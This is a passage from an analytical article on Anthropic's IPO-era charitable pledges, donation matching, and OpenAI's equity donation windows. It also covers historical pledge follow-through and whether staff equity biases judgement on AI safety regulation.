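The cautious wording helps protect the company from lawsuits. A company can be sued for misleading investors in a registration statement, but a buyer who had read that the pledges were revocable would have little basis for a complaint if a founder later kept the shares. The wording is therefore weak evidence that the founders intend to back out. But a charity that made plans based on the $112 billion would probably have no legal claim to any of it.

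Nothing suggests that Anthropic will match the founders' gifts. Matching half of the founders' holdings on the early employees' terms would require about 2.5 billion new shares, or 15% of the company, worth $210 billion at the offer price, and other shareholders would probably object. The founders would still avoid tax on the gains in any shares they give away, but without a match, a charity would receive one dollar for each dollar of stock they give, compared with four for each dollar from an early employee.

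The founders have promised 80% of their equity, compared with a matched maximum of 50% for employees on the early terms, but the founders' commitment is looser. They could keep the promise and still jointly control most shareholder votes. Sataua points out that a founder could give away 98% of the Class A shares they held at the listing and still help decide how to cast those votes.

Dario Amodei first set out the pledge in a January essay, as part of an argument about inequality. He wrote that people who grow rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences, and warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". A founder could follow that reasoning by spending the whole 80% on poverty relief or help for displaced workers and giving nothing to AI safety groups.

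### When charities can expect the money

The 180-day lockup on most employees' shares runs from the prospectus of 18 November 2026 to 17 May 2027, but could end sooner, after Anthropic reports its results for the first quarter of 2027. Some of the founders' shares unlock at around the same time. The rest stay locked until the company reports its third-quarter results or until 18 November 2027, whichever comes first.

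After the lockup, an employee can transfer her shares to a donor-advised fund and take the tax deduction immediately, and the fund's provider can sell the shares within days. A private foundation must generally pay out about 5% of its assets each year, but donor-advised funds have no minimum. An employee who transfers $4 million in shares in May 2027 could therefore leave the proceeds and the match in the account for a decade.

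A donor may have good reasons to wait. Charities can struggle to spend a windfall well, and she may want time to learn about a field or to save the money until it could do more. Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches funders with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Adam Nash, the chief executive of Daffy, which provides donor-advised funds, expects AI employees to give sooner than earlier donors did because they already see the technology's effects. He has a commercial interest in a hopeful view, but people who expect AI to transform the world within a few years have an unusual reason to hurry.

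### OpenAI's donation windows

OpenAI's staff have had far less control over when they give. OpenAI (2025) warns that nobody may transfer or pledge its equity without its written consent, and that any attempt to do so is void. An employee could promise a charity the proceeds of a future sale, but she couldn't put shares in a donor-advised fund unless the company agreed.

OpenAI opened donation rounds in 2021 and 2022, then held none for about three years. When staff could sell shares in early 2024, the company told them to expect a donation round soon afterwards, but it put the plan on hold indefinitely. Newsio's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reports that internal messages in June of that year described donation rounds as likely to be open "to active employees only" and "not guaranteed to happen". Anyone who resigned over safety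 therefore risked losing the chance to donate shares they had already earned.

OpenAI said it had to keep tight control over its list of shareholders because of its unusual structure, in which a nonprofit oversaw a business. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that closing funding rounds and converting the business to a for-profit form had to come first. AllMind AI's *OpenAI employees say company has thwarted efforts to donate equity*, a summary of a press report, raises the possibility that the company also did not want certain AI safety nonprofits as shareholders. If so, OpenAI would have held up money for its critics to protect its own interests. However, the summary offers this only as a potential concern, and the restructuring is enough to explain a long delay.

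The next window opened in November 2025, shortly after OpenAI completed the restructuring and about 18 months later than staff had expected. Field reports in *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* that the equity team invited both current and former employees with eligible shares to take part. That was better for former staff than the 2024 messages had suggested. People who had received six-figure grants in 2019 could now give away millions of dollars.

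Participants had little time to decide whether to donate, and some found it hard to take part at all. A tender offer must stay open for at least 20 business days, but the donation window was significantly shorter, even though OpenAI strongly advised participants to consult a tax or financial adviser first.

Others had fewer shares left to give because they hadn't known a donation round was coming. In October, the month before the round, staff could sell shares for about $430 each. By the time of the round a share was worth about $483, so an employee who had sold in October in order to give had missed a 12% rise and also owed tax on her gain. HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* adds that the delay troubled staff partly because OpenAI had used the chance to donate equity as a recruiting tool.

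OpenAI does not appear to have announced another round since, or a match like Anthropic's. If it listed on the stock market, its employees could give away tradable shares once any lockup had ended, without waiting for a window.

Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta can generally give vested stock to a donor-advised fund whenever company trading rules permit, because Alphabet and Meta shares trade publicly. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't seem to advertise equity matches at ratios close to Anthropic's. An early Anthropic employee can therefore direct up to four times as much to charity as a Google DeepMind researcher who gives away stock of the same value.

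## What a pledge reveals about motive and how often pledges are kept

A gift is good evidence of a strong motive only if someone with a weak motive would not have made it. Economists call this costly signalling. An early Anthropic employee can turn one dollar of shares into four dollars for charity, so she doesn't need to care much about charity to take part. Pledges can also lapse or take decades to become gifts, as the records of earlier donors show.

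### What each kind of gift costs

Suppose an employee thinks a dollar for her favourite charity is worth *v* cents of her own spending money. She will give if *v* plus any gain in reputation exceeds what it costs her to give the charity a dollar. An observer can conclude only that *v* is greater than that cost minus the gain in reputation. The table shows the cost for a Californian who paid almost nothing for her shares and faces the top tax rates.

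| Gift | Shares given up per charitable dollar | Spending money given up per charitable dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Matched 3-to-1 | 25 cents | 16 cents |
| Matched 1-to-1 | 50 cents | 31 cents |
| Unmatched | $1 | 63 cents |

An early employee might therefore pledge even if she values a dollar given to charity less than a fifth as much as a dollar she keeps. To give the same shares without a match, she would have to value the charitable dollar about four times as highly. The income tax deduction can lower all these costs further.

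Some invented figures show how much a match weakens the evidence. Suppose a third of staff have strong charitable motives, and that with a generous match, 90% of them and 30% of their colleagues pledge. Half the staff then take part, roughly as at Anthropic, but only 60% of participants have strong motives. Without a match, perhaps 60% of the strongly motivated and 3% of the rest would give. Far fewer people would take part, but about 91% of them would have strong motives.

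Those motives may have nothing to do with AI, since the match covers other causes. In July, Fore (2026) reported in *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* that a popular technology podcast had prompted a wave of gifts from AI workers for farm animal welfare. Those donors may also worry about AI, but their gifts are not evidence that they do. A gift to an AI safety group would be better evidence, although a donor-advised fund does not have to disclose who recommended a grant.

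The founders get no match, but their pledge demands little of them for other reasons. *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* (Lake, 2026) puts Clark's wealth at $23.3 billion. If he gave away 80%, he would still have about $4.7 billion, and his daily life need not change. *The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Institute for Policy Studies, a research centre that works on inequality, estimates that the richest American donors can save up to 74 cents in income, capital gains and estate taxes for each dollar they give. At that rate, a founder who would otherwise leave the money to his heirs gives up only 26 cents per charitable dollar, about what an early employee gives up in shares under the 3-to-1 match. Because founders can also revoke the pledge, they have so far risked little more than embarrassment.

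Better evidence of the founders' motives comes from before they were rich. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, recalls that he and Dario Amodei discussed which charitable causes could do the most good during a car journey when both were doctoral students, AsiaOne reports. Another founder, Ben Mann, published a blog post in 2019 titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist", according to Transformer. Saying such things required no sacrifice, but neither man had an Anthropic fortune to justify at the time.

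Refusing equity is much more expensive. An early employee who turned down $8 million in shares would give up about $5 million in spending money, and charities would not get the $16 million she could have sent them through the match. Her refusal would be strong evidence that she didn't want to profit from the lab, but weak evidence of generosity, since someone who cared mainly about funding good causes would take the shares and give them away. Jacob Coxon similarly gave up money that no charity received when he quit two months before his Anthropic shares began to vest.

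Refusing equity is also a smaller sacrifice for someone who is already rich. In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and his husband, Oliver Mulherin, signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to give away at least half their wealth. Altman had said he owned no OpenAI equity, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy cited an estimate that his other investments had made him worth $2 billion. The couple wrote that they would focus their giving "on supporting technology that helps create abundance". Neither forgoing equity nor signing the pledge committed Altman to fund AI safety.

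Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who fund much of Coefficient Giving's work, invested early in Anthropic. In 2025 they moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they would not gain personally, a spokesperson told The New York Times. This kept the money available for charity. Moskovitz already had a fortune from Facebook, so the sacrifice was probably easier for them than for an employee whose wealth is nearly all in Anthropic shares.

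### Promises made before staff could sell

Some early employees gave up more than the low cost of a matched pledge today suggests. Transformer describes the February 2026 tender offer as the first chance for Anthropic's staff to sell. Anyone who had made a binding pledge years earlier did so without knowing whether the shares would ever be worth much, and couldn't back out once they became valuable.

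Suppose an early employee had $1 million in savings and shares with a 10% chance of becoming worth $20 million and a 90% chance of becoming worthless. A binding pledge to give away half the shares would cost her $1 million on average, or a third of the $3 million she could expect to have. That would be a real sacrifice, but she would pay only if she became rich, when money would matter less to her. If each doubling of her wealth adds equally to her wellbeing, a common assumption in economics, the pledge would reduce her expected wellbeing as much as losing about 6% of her wealth whether or not she became rich.

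Her view of AI could make the sacrifice smaller still. If she expects advanced AI either to kill everyone or to make everyone prosperous within a decade, she has less use for a large retirement fund. She therefore loses less by pledging than an equally generous colleague who expects ordinary life to continue.

Staff who give beyond the matched half offer clearer evidence of their motives, because those extra donations are unmatched. There don't seem to be public figures on how many have promised to do this. Once an employee has made a binding pledge, handing over the shares reveals little more about her motives, because she has no choice.

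### How often earlier donors kept their promises

The Giving Pledge is the closest precedent for the Anthropic founders' promise. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched it in 2010. Signers may give during their lives or at death, and nobody enforces the pledge or officially tracks who has kept it.

Collins and colleagues therefore built their own record of giving from foundations' tax returns, press reports and donors' announcements. They focused on the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in 2010, and on all 22 American signers who had died. For each, they divided known giving by the sum of that giving and the signer's wealth, using current wealth for the living and final wealth for the dead.

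Of the original signers, 32 were still billionaires, and they had given away an average of 17.8%. Only one couple among them, Laura and John Arnold, had given away more than half, with $4.76 billion given and $2.93 billion left. The 22 signers who had died had given away an average of 43%, and eight of them had given at least half, though some estates were still unsettled.

These figures probably understate the signers' giving, because donor-advised funds and private companies don't have to reveal who gave what. Fortune (2026) reports that a spokesperson for the Giving Pledge called the review misleading for excluding gifts to foundations. That criticism seems mistaken, since the review's total of $206 billion includes about $164 billion that the original signers gave to private foundations. Including those gifts makes the donors look more generous, because a foundation can hold the money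 for years before a working charity receives it.

The method also lowers living signers' scores when their wealth grows after they give. The 32 billionaires' combined wealth grew by 283% after they signed. Someone who gave away half of a $2 billion fortune on the first day, and whose remaining $1 billion then grew by 283%, would score only 21%. The low average could therefore reflect fast-growing fortunes as much as slow giving. But the pledge covers gains too, so this donor would still have to give another $1.4 billion.

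Warren Buffett's case shows how a donor with most of his wealth in one company can give for years without catching up with its growth. In 2006 he set aside Berkshire Hathaway shares worth $36 billion, or 83% of his wealth. He planned to give 5% of the remaining shares to the Gates Foundation each year, which would leave about 40% of them after 18 years. By 2024 he had given roughly $55 billion in total, yet he was still worth $162 billion in 2025. Anthropic's founders have promised a similar fraction of their wealth, also mostly in one company's shares, and could keep giving for decades without catching up. Buffett did keep his gifts from piling up in a foundation by requiring the Gates Foundation to spend each one in full the following year.

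The comparison with the Giving Pledge is much weaker for staff. Most are far less rich than its signers, and many have pledged a fixed fraction of their shares under a company plan. Once an employee transfers the shares, any later gain belongs to the charity or donor-advised fund, so she doesn't have to keep giving more as the price rises.

Staff with ties to effective altruism may have more in common with people who take Giving What We Can's 10% pledge. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, measured how many pledgers recorded any donation in each year after signing. For people who had joined since 2013, the share followed a simple curve:

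P(t) = 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52^t

Here t is the number of years since the person pledged. The share starts at 59%, falls to 44% a year later and levels off just below 30% after about five years. Among those who continue to record gifts, the average stays fairly steady at $8,500 a year.

Whitfield tried to find out how many pledgers give without recording it. In an initial survey, 20 of 48 respondents with no recorded donations in 2023 confirmed that they had given nothing to highly effective charities that year, and 28 did not. But only about 10% of this group had replied, and people who had given were probably more willing to answer. In a follow-up sent to 50 people who had not replied, all six who named a figure said they had given nothing to such charities, while two others said they had donated but gave no amount. Together, the surveys suggest that about 40% of pledgers gave to highly effective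 charities in 2023. Six answers are weak evidence for that estimate, but it makes it unlikely that unrecorded gifts explain most of the decline.

Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* found that people drop out faster than the organisation had previously thought, but that those who stay give more over time. People who tried a temporary pledge before making the lifelong one also continued at much higher rates. An employee who already donates regularly may therefore be more likely to keep a pledge than one whose first gift will be her Anthropic shares.

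Lab staff also have advantages that most of these pledgers lacked. New Giving What We Can pledgers are about 30 on average and must choose to give from their income year after year. Most of those who answered the follow-up said they intended to give later or lacked the income. An Anthropic employee can fulfil her whole pledge with one transfer of shares, and has a large match as an incentive. If her enthusiasm fades after that, the money still goes to charity, though she may choose different charities.

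Founders Pledge is a charity that works with entrepreneurs who commit part of what they make from their businesses to charity. It has no connection to the Anthropic founders' promise. By April 2025 its members had pledged more than $11.5 billion and donated over $1.5 billion, about 13% of the amount pledged. Over all of 2025 they pledged another $1.5 billion and gave $359 million to charity.

Founders Pledge's members generally owe the money they pledge only after they sell their company or their shares, and many start-ups never reach that point, so the unpaid 87% doesn't show that members broke their pledges. Recent pledges also hold down the ratio of money paid to money pledged, because the total pledged keeps growing as new members join. These members are spread over many businesses, including Canva and Monzo, and reach a sale at different times. Nearly all of Anthropic's staff will be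 free to transfer shares within the same few months of 2027, so their first few years after the lockup will be a better test of whether they follow through than this ratio is.

### Changing values and reasons to wait

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of effective altruism, expects some donors to stop caring about the causes they promised to support, which effective altruists call value drift. Torres told Transformer that it "actually has happened, including with leading figures". The Giving What We Can figures are consistent with that, although they don't distinguish people who changed their minds from people who ran short of money. Value drift could reduce the amount founders give, because they can withdraw their pledges. Staff who have made binding pledges can still change which charities they recommend, so value drift would mainly affect where their money goes.

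Leif Wenar trusts most of Anthropic's staff to keep their word. This is a judgement of their character, and nobody can check it against their behaviour until they are free to give. He would be "very enthusiastic" if they spent the money on improving their own industry, which they know better than anyone.

David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, a publication about major donors, expects the money to arrive late. He told Transformer that the very rich tend to give modestly or not at all at first, partly because they are busy. He thinks Anthropic's donors will eventually follow through, "because what else are you going to do with all the money?" That is a good reason to expect billionaires to give, but it also means their gifts will be weak evidence of their motives, since a founder could give for that reason without caring much about AI or anything else.

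Callahan also sees signs that technology donors are starting earlier. Previous billionaires often waited until they retired, whereas Moskovitz and Mark Zuckerberg set up their philanthropies around the time Facebook went public. But donors who start early don't necessarily give their money away quickly. Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, signed the Giving Pledge in 2010, and their wealth had grown by more than 4,000% by 2025.

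Beliefs about AI could lead lab donors to give sooner. Many expect AI to transform the world within a few years, and a grant to prevent a catastrophe is useless if it arrives afterwards. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that AI wealth comes with a sense of "extreme peril" and of great promise, which should make its owners give more urgently. But he also thinks few technology executives have managed to give away their whole fortunes.

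The same beliefs can justify holding the shares. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy may think Anthropic is still undervalued and waiting will let her give much more. Anthropic's value rose steeply during 2026, so people who waited can point to a recent success.

A donor could weigh the expected growth of her shares against the risk of giving too late. If she expects the shares to grow by *g* over the next year, and *p* is the chance that her gift would by then come too late to help, waiting is better only if (1 + *g*)(1 − *p*) is greater than 1. If she puts *p* at 20%, she would need to expect growth of more than 25% to justify waiting.

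The rule overstates the case for waiting, because *g* and *p* are linked. Anthropic's shares will probably rise most if AI advances very quickly, which is also when a donor has the least time to use the money. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project to detect new pathogens, argued in December 2025 that a dollar given before a wave of Anthropic money would be worth more than one given after it, because charities would need each gift less once the wave arrived. Staff who hold their shares until after their colleagues have given may have more to give but find that their favourite charities already have as much as they can spend.

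## The financial interest that remains after a pledge

At Anthropic, a pledge usually does not remove most of a donor's financial interest in the lab's success, contrary to the favourable argument's third premise. The company matches pledges of at most half of an employee's shares, so someone who pledges up to the cap keeps at least half of her private stake. She also acquires a charitable stake, because funding for the causes she wants to support now depends on the share price too.

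### Private and charitable losses

Suppose an early employee owns 100 shares and pledges 50. She keeps 50, and with the 3-to-1 match her causes will receive 200. A law then restricts the release of dangerous models, and Anthropic's share price falls by 20%. She loses the value of 10 shares at the old price, instead of the 20 she would have lost without the pledge, but her causes lose the value of 40.

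The table gives the losses from the same fall for several people who each start with 100 shares.

| Pledge | Shares kept | Shares for charity | Private loss | Charitable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Later hire pledges 25 | 75 | 50 | 15 | 10 |
| Early employee pledges 50 | 50 | 200 | 10 | 40 |
| Early employee pledges all 100 | 0 | 250 | 0 | 50 |
| Founder pledges 80, unmatched | 20 | 80 | 4 | 16 |

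The founder's row applies only if he makes the gift. Until then he can change his mind and keep all 100 shares, so his private loss could still be 20.

Halving the employee's private loss in dollars may not halve how much she minds it. Suppose the 100 shares are worth $8 million and she has another $1 million in savings. The fall takes her wealth from $9 million to $7.4 million without a pledge, and from $5 million to $4.2 million with one. If each doubling of wealth adds equally to her wellbeing, the pledge reduces the harm to her by only about a tenth, because it leaves her with less money and each dollar matters more. The reduction would be closer to half if she had large savings or expected to earn a high salary for decades.

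The charitable loss arises only while somebody holds the pledged shares for charity. Once a donor-advised fund sells them, the causes have cash and no longer depend on Anthropic's share price. But most staff can't transfer their shares until spring 2027, and the price could change a lot before then. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. That fall was larger than the one in the example and wasn't caused by a new law.

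### When a donor should back the law

A donor should back the law if the value of the risk it removes exceeds her private loss plus the charitable loss, each weighted by how much she cares about it. In symbols, she should back it if

rH > aP + cC

Here r is how much the law lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and H is how bad she thinks the catastrophe would be. P and C are the private and charitable losses, and a and c are the weights she gives to a dollar of each. The rule leaves out the law's other effects, such as delays to useful products.

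For the employee with $8 million in shares and a matched pledge, P is $800,000, or about $500,000 after the tax she would have paid on a sale. Suppose she would pay $200,000 to lower her own chance of dying by one percentage point. If she cared only about her money and her life, the law would have to cut the chance of human extinction by 2.5 percentage points to be worth the loss. If she also valued the lives of everyone else on Earth combined at 100 times her own, a cut of 0.025 points would be enough. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that even an entirely selfish person would probably do better if superintelligence came at least a few years later, after more safety research.

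Her causes lose $3.2 million, which would have saved 640 people if they could save a life for every $5,000. With eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by one in ten million saves 800 lives on average, so even a reduction that small outweighs this loss.

But the law would also reduce what her colleagues, the founders and the company can give. At $95 a share, the staff pledges, the company's matches, the founders' pledge and the company's own fund were together worth about $284 billion. A 20% fall in the share price would cost charities $57 billion, enough to save 11 million lives at the same price per life. To offset that loss, the law would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 0.14 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 10% need only believe that the law would reduce it by a seventieth. The true threshold is probably lower, because charities could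 not keep saving lives at that price with so much money, and some of the money may never arrive.

People who think extinction is a real possibility should therefore often accept both losses. The comparison is closer for a donor who would have spent the money on AI safety, because that money would also have reduced the risk. Suppose a quarter of the $57 billion, or about $14 billion, would have gone to AI safety. If the donor thinks this money would have lowered the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point, the law has to lower it by more than that to be worth the loss.

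An impartial outsider would also regret that charities had less to spend, so counting that loss is not in itself a bias. She would care much less about the employee's private loss. The charitable stake distorts a donor's judgement if she overrates her own causes or what extra money could do for them.

Still, a pledge can give an employee more reason to want a high share price. Pledging 50 shares is worthwhile to her if she values 200 shares for charity above 50 for herself, which means that c is more than a quarter of a. After the pledge, her weighted loss from the 20% fall is 10a + 40c instead of 20a, which is larger under the same condition. So anyone who pledged because she valued the result for charity has more to lose, by her own values, than if she had kept all her shares. This would not apply to someone who pledged mainly for her reputation, and it stops applying once the fund sells.

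### From a law to a grant

A donor doesn't decide whether a law passes. Her grant to a campaign raises the chance that it passes by some small amount, q, which scales down the benefit and both losses equally. If the law is worth backing at all, it is still worth backing after that adjustment. But the grant must also do more good than the same money would do elsewhere, so she should fund the campaign only if

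q(rH − aP − cC) > B

where B is the value of her best alternative grant.

Her stake can therefore change where she gives without making her oppose the law. Suppose a campaign for binding limits and a research project would reduce the risk equally, but only the campaign would hurt Anthropic's business. A donor who counts her own losses will choose the research, however much she fears extinction, because the two options differ only in what she would lose. Exact ties must be rare, though, and if extinction matters to her as much as it should, even a small advantage in risk reduction would outweigh her losses, provided she could see that the campaign had it.

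She usually can't measure how much the law would reduce risk, so she has to guess how many votes the campaign would change, how well officials would enforce the law and how rival labs would respond. Suppose the law is worthwhile if it removes at least half a percentage point of risk, and her unbiased estimate is one point. A bias that lowers her estimate to 0.4 would make her reject the law, even if she never consciously weighs her shares against human survival.

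Doubt about whether the law would help at all can do more damage. Many serious people worry that restricting a careful lab would give the lead to a careless one, or to a Chinese one. A donor persuaded of this will put r below zero, and their fear of extinction then becomes a reason to oppose the law. The worry may be right, but it is also convenient for the careful lab's shareholders. Experiments on ownership and attitudes can help show how much ownership changes people's judgement.

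The stake doesn't always give staff a reason to prefer weaker regulation. A law requiring safety tests that Anthropic already runs might burden its competitors more and raise Anthropic's share price. Its staff would then have a financial reason to overestimate the law's benefits. Staff also have little financial reason to fear a grant that harms only a rival lab, unless they own shares in that lab too.

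### The exchange over Carlsmith's equity

When Carlsmith explained his move to Anthropic in a November 2025 post, a commenter named Adam asked why he felt comfortable accepting equity. Adam argued that someone who helps shape a model's values should make sure he won't lose a huge sum if he concludes that further training or release is unsafe. Adam thought that people who influence risk assessments should ideally avoid all AI stocks, but that the conflict is much worse with an employer's shares, because staff have more influence over their own company's value.

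In his reply, Carlsmith accepted that the conflict was real. He wrote that equity might bias his judgement or simply give him a reason to prefer something bad for the world. The same applied to other employees, and above all to the company's leaders, who have the most equity and the most influence. Refusing the shares would do much to solve the problem, though even a cash salary could discourage him from making trouble.

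He decided to accept them for now, partly because of what he could donate. He guessed that many effective altruists should be glad that various Anthropic employees had taken equity, depending on how much they gave and to whom. He also gave personal reasons, including security, help for his family, the possibility of raising children and the freedom to pay for his own projects. He planned to keep his finances comfortable enough that he could leave, or the shares could lose value, without causing him hardship. He said he might give up the equity later if his role or his understanding changed.

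He says openly that he wants money for independence and a family, so he has a personal stake in the share price, even if he would never knowingly trade safety for money. His plan to live within his means would reduce that stake, but outsiders can't check whether he follows it.

Drake Thomas, who works on pretraining at Anthropic and has made a binding pledge of half their equity, offered a different defence in the discussion. Thomas thought the shares had little effect on their decisions and that the good the money could do was worth the remaining conflict of interest. They could not recall ever thinking about their equity when arguing inside the company for something commercially costly. They also suggested that someone really motivated by their shares would put more effort into avoiding tax.

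Another commenter objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Thomas agreed that this was a risk and that outsiders had good reason to doubt such a report, but believed that friends, colleagues and a secure, prestigious job influenced them far more than equity did. Thomas guessed that even the choice between living in Berkeley and San Francisco affects a person's views on these questions at least ten times as much as equity does.

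If so, giving up the shares would remove only a small part of the bias. The shares could still do harm, since an employee's financial and social interests can point the same way. One reply drew the opposite conclusion to Thomas's, arguing that staff should refuse equity and also have an explicit plan for resisting the views of the people around them.

### Small individual stakes in a large shared pool

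Thomas also argued that their own pledged shares hardly changed their altruistic reasons for wanting Anthropic to succeed. Colleagues with similar charitable aims hold far more equity, so Thomas would have had "99% as much" incentive without any shares.

The figure is plausible. If Thomas's pledge and match came to $16 million, like those of the early employee with $8 million in shares, colleagues with the same aims would have to be giving about $1.6 billion for the claim to be true. That is only 2% of the $76 billion in staff pledges and matches.

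The argument is a fair defence of one person's decision to hold equity. If Thomas gave up every share, the charitable stake would fall by 1%. Giving up the shares would also end their private stake, which is a reason to do it, but they would still care almost as much about the company's success. Adam's remedy would therefore solve less of the problem than it seems to.

It also makes the conflict larger for the group. Each employee with popular charitable aims may be right that her own shares make little difference, but together those shares are the whole pool. An employee who refuses equity still has nearly the full charitable stake if she wants her colleagues to fund the same causes. So does someone at a charity that hopes for their money, even if she has never worked at a lab.

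The shared stake can affect the quality of giving by pushing donors' estimates in the same direction. If 2,000 donors pool their estimates of a law's benefit, their individual errors mostly cancel, but any error they share remains in full. The donors may then take their agreement as evidence that they are right.

This doesn't prove that such an error exists. A donor who understands the shared stake could seek advice from people who don't expect any Anthropic money, or choose a grantmaker with no connection to the company. But she can't remove the problem by finding that her own shares are too small to matter.

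### Remedies and their costs

An employee or a lab can reduce the conflict in several ways. The table uses the same 100 shares and 20% fall, and counts only stakes from the employee's own equity.

| Remedy | Private loss | Charitable loss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash pay instead of shares | 0 | 0 | Loses the match and any growth |
| Irrevocable gift of all shares | 0 | 50 | Leaves her no wealth from the equity |
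| Early sale of kept and donated shares | 0 | 0 | Brings forward tax and gives up growth |
| Refusal without replacement pay | 0 | 0 | Costs her and her causes the whole sum |

Cash pay would suit staff who judge whether models are safe, since their employer could pay them well without tying their pay to their conclusions. Carlsmith raised this possibility and some problems with it. Equity is such a large part of pay that a lab would need a great deal of cash to replace it. If safety staff instead gave up their shares without compensation, or if their peers merely expected them to take a large pay cut, talented researchers might choose better-paid work on making models more powerful. Staff paid in cash would also still depend on the lab for their jobs.

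Thomas said that pledging half their equity to charities might have been a mistake, because political gifts could be worth more than the tax savings and the match. An employee paid in cash could instead support a candidate or a political committee as soon as her salary arrived.

Irrevocably giving away all the shares ends the private stake while letting the donor choose where the money goes. In the example, charity receives 250 shares, because only the first 50 are matched. Until the fund sells, the charitable stake is larger than under any other option, and the employee has to live on her salary and savings. Thomas had seriously considered this option, mainly so that others could see that one employee was free of this particular bias.

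Selling early can end both stakes. The employee sells the shares she keeps and spreads the money across other investments, and the donor-advised fund does the same with the shares it receives. Of the remedies in the table, only this one could make the shared pool less dependent on Anthropic without reducing what charities can expect to receive on the day of the sale. Early selling would have to be common to have that effect, because one employee's sale leaves her colleagues' pledged shares unsold.

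Sellers give up any later gains. Someone who sold at Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion received between a quarter and a third of what the same shares were worth at the offer price nine months later. The staff who had thought that valuation too low were right. Thomas thinks that many people who could sell in earlier rounds increased their stakes in Anthropic by using the proceeds to exercise more options, because the tax rules made this a powerful way to be able to donate more later.

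Money that has reached a charity is much safer. After the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, charities had to return grants from the Future Fund, which FTX had financed. Jeff Kaufman told Transformer that charities would not have to return gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic equity, even if the whole AI industry collapsed. Charities could still lose gifts that donors had promised but not yet made, and the value of any shares they hadn't sold.

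Refusing equity is the most visible way to remove the private stake, but charities then lose both the shares and the match. An employee might still do more good by refusing if her work affects decisions about dangerous models. For a similar reason, one commenter cared more about Carlsmith's equity than Thomas's, expecting that Carlsmith might someday need to be visibly free of financial conflicts of interest.

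Holding equity can also make a warning more convincing to colleagues, because an employee who urges them to delay a release can point out that she would lose money too. Another commenter argued that the public is less likely to be convinced, because many people already suspect that companies talk about extinction to promote their products. Refusing equity would therefore add the most credibility with people outside the company.

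On the day of the IPO, Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic before his equity vested, spoke at a protest outside the company's San Francisco headquarters. Nolan reports that more than 100 people were there to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful AI without human direction. An industry-wide ban would probably also hurt OpenAI, in which Coxon still owns shares. His case is evidence that a person can campaign against their own remaining financial interest, although he had already decided that the industry was too dangerous to work in.

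An easier remedy is to decide in advance what would justify leaving. One Anthropic employee wrote down a set of personal commitments, some before joining and others as new issues arose, and published a sample. The employee would quit if they concluded that the company was bad for the world overall, or if it severely or wilfully breached its safety policy. They also resolved not to count either their pay or their pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. Nobody can enforce these commitments, and the employee must still judge whether Anthropic has become bad for the world.

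### Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who invested early in Anthropic, faced the same conflict. Moskovitz was also a board observer there, which let him attend directors' meetings without a vote. They moved their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025. Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, put the stake's value at $500 million and wrote that the nonprofit would reinvest the returns.

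The transfer turned the couple's private stake in those shares into a charitable one. The holding would have been worth billions by the time of the IPO, according to a New York Times article quoted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. If it were worth $5 billion, a 20% fall would cost the nonprofit $1 billion and the couple nothing personally. Coacci reports that the couple gave away a little over $600 million in 2025, up to November.

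On the day of the listing, Moskovitz nonetheless told the newspaper that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and every other frontier company should slow down, which could cause such a fall. His large charitable stake didn't stop him from saying this publicly, but he was in an easier position than most staff because he was already rich and didn't have to face colleagues at Anthropic.

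A spokesman declined to name the nonprofit that holds the stake, so outsiders can't tell whether it has sold any shares, who decides when to sell, or which causes will receive the proceeds. If the nonprofit sold its shares and spread the money across other investments, it would no longer have a stake either.

Jaan Tallinn, another early investor in Anthropic, says people often ask why he invests in AI if he is worried about it. He considers this a fair criticism, though he doubts that AI would have advanced much more slowly without his money. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, declined a chance to invest in the company, so he has no Anthropic shares that could bias his judgement or fund donations.

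## Evidence that financial stakes and workplaces change judgement

Owning shares in an AI lab might lead a donor to underestimate how much a law would reduce the risk from AI, even if she would never knowingly put her shares ahead of human survival. People often buy shares in companies they already like, so comparing shareholders with other people can't show whether ownership has this effect. Several research teams have therefore given people shares at random and asked about their views later.

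### Small shareholdings and political views

Jha and Shayo (2018), in *Valuing Peace*, studied 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters in the weeks before the March 2015 election. They offered 1,036 Israeli or Palestinian shares, or vouchers to buy shares, worth about $50 or $100, and let them trade a little each week. The other 309 got nothing. The researchers asked about politics in separate, anonymous surveys, and hardly any participants connected these with the trading.

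The offer of shares raised the chance of voting for parties that favoured peace talks by 4 to 6 percentage points, from 25% among people who got nothing. Progress toward peace tends to raise share prices, so owners had a financial reason to vote that way. But the researchers had cashed out about a third of the owners just before the election, and their votes shifted at least as much as those of owners who still held shares. Owners also became somewhat more hopeful about what a peace agreement would do for Israel's economy, but they didn't expect to be better off themselves. The published version, Jha and Shayo (2019), also concludes that a direct material incentive doesn't explain the result.

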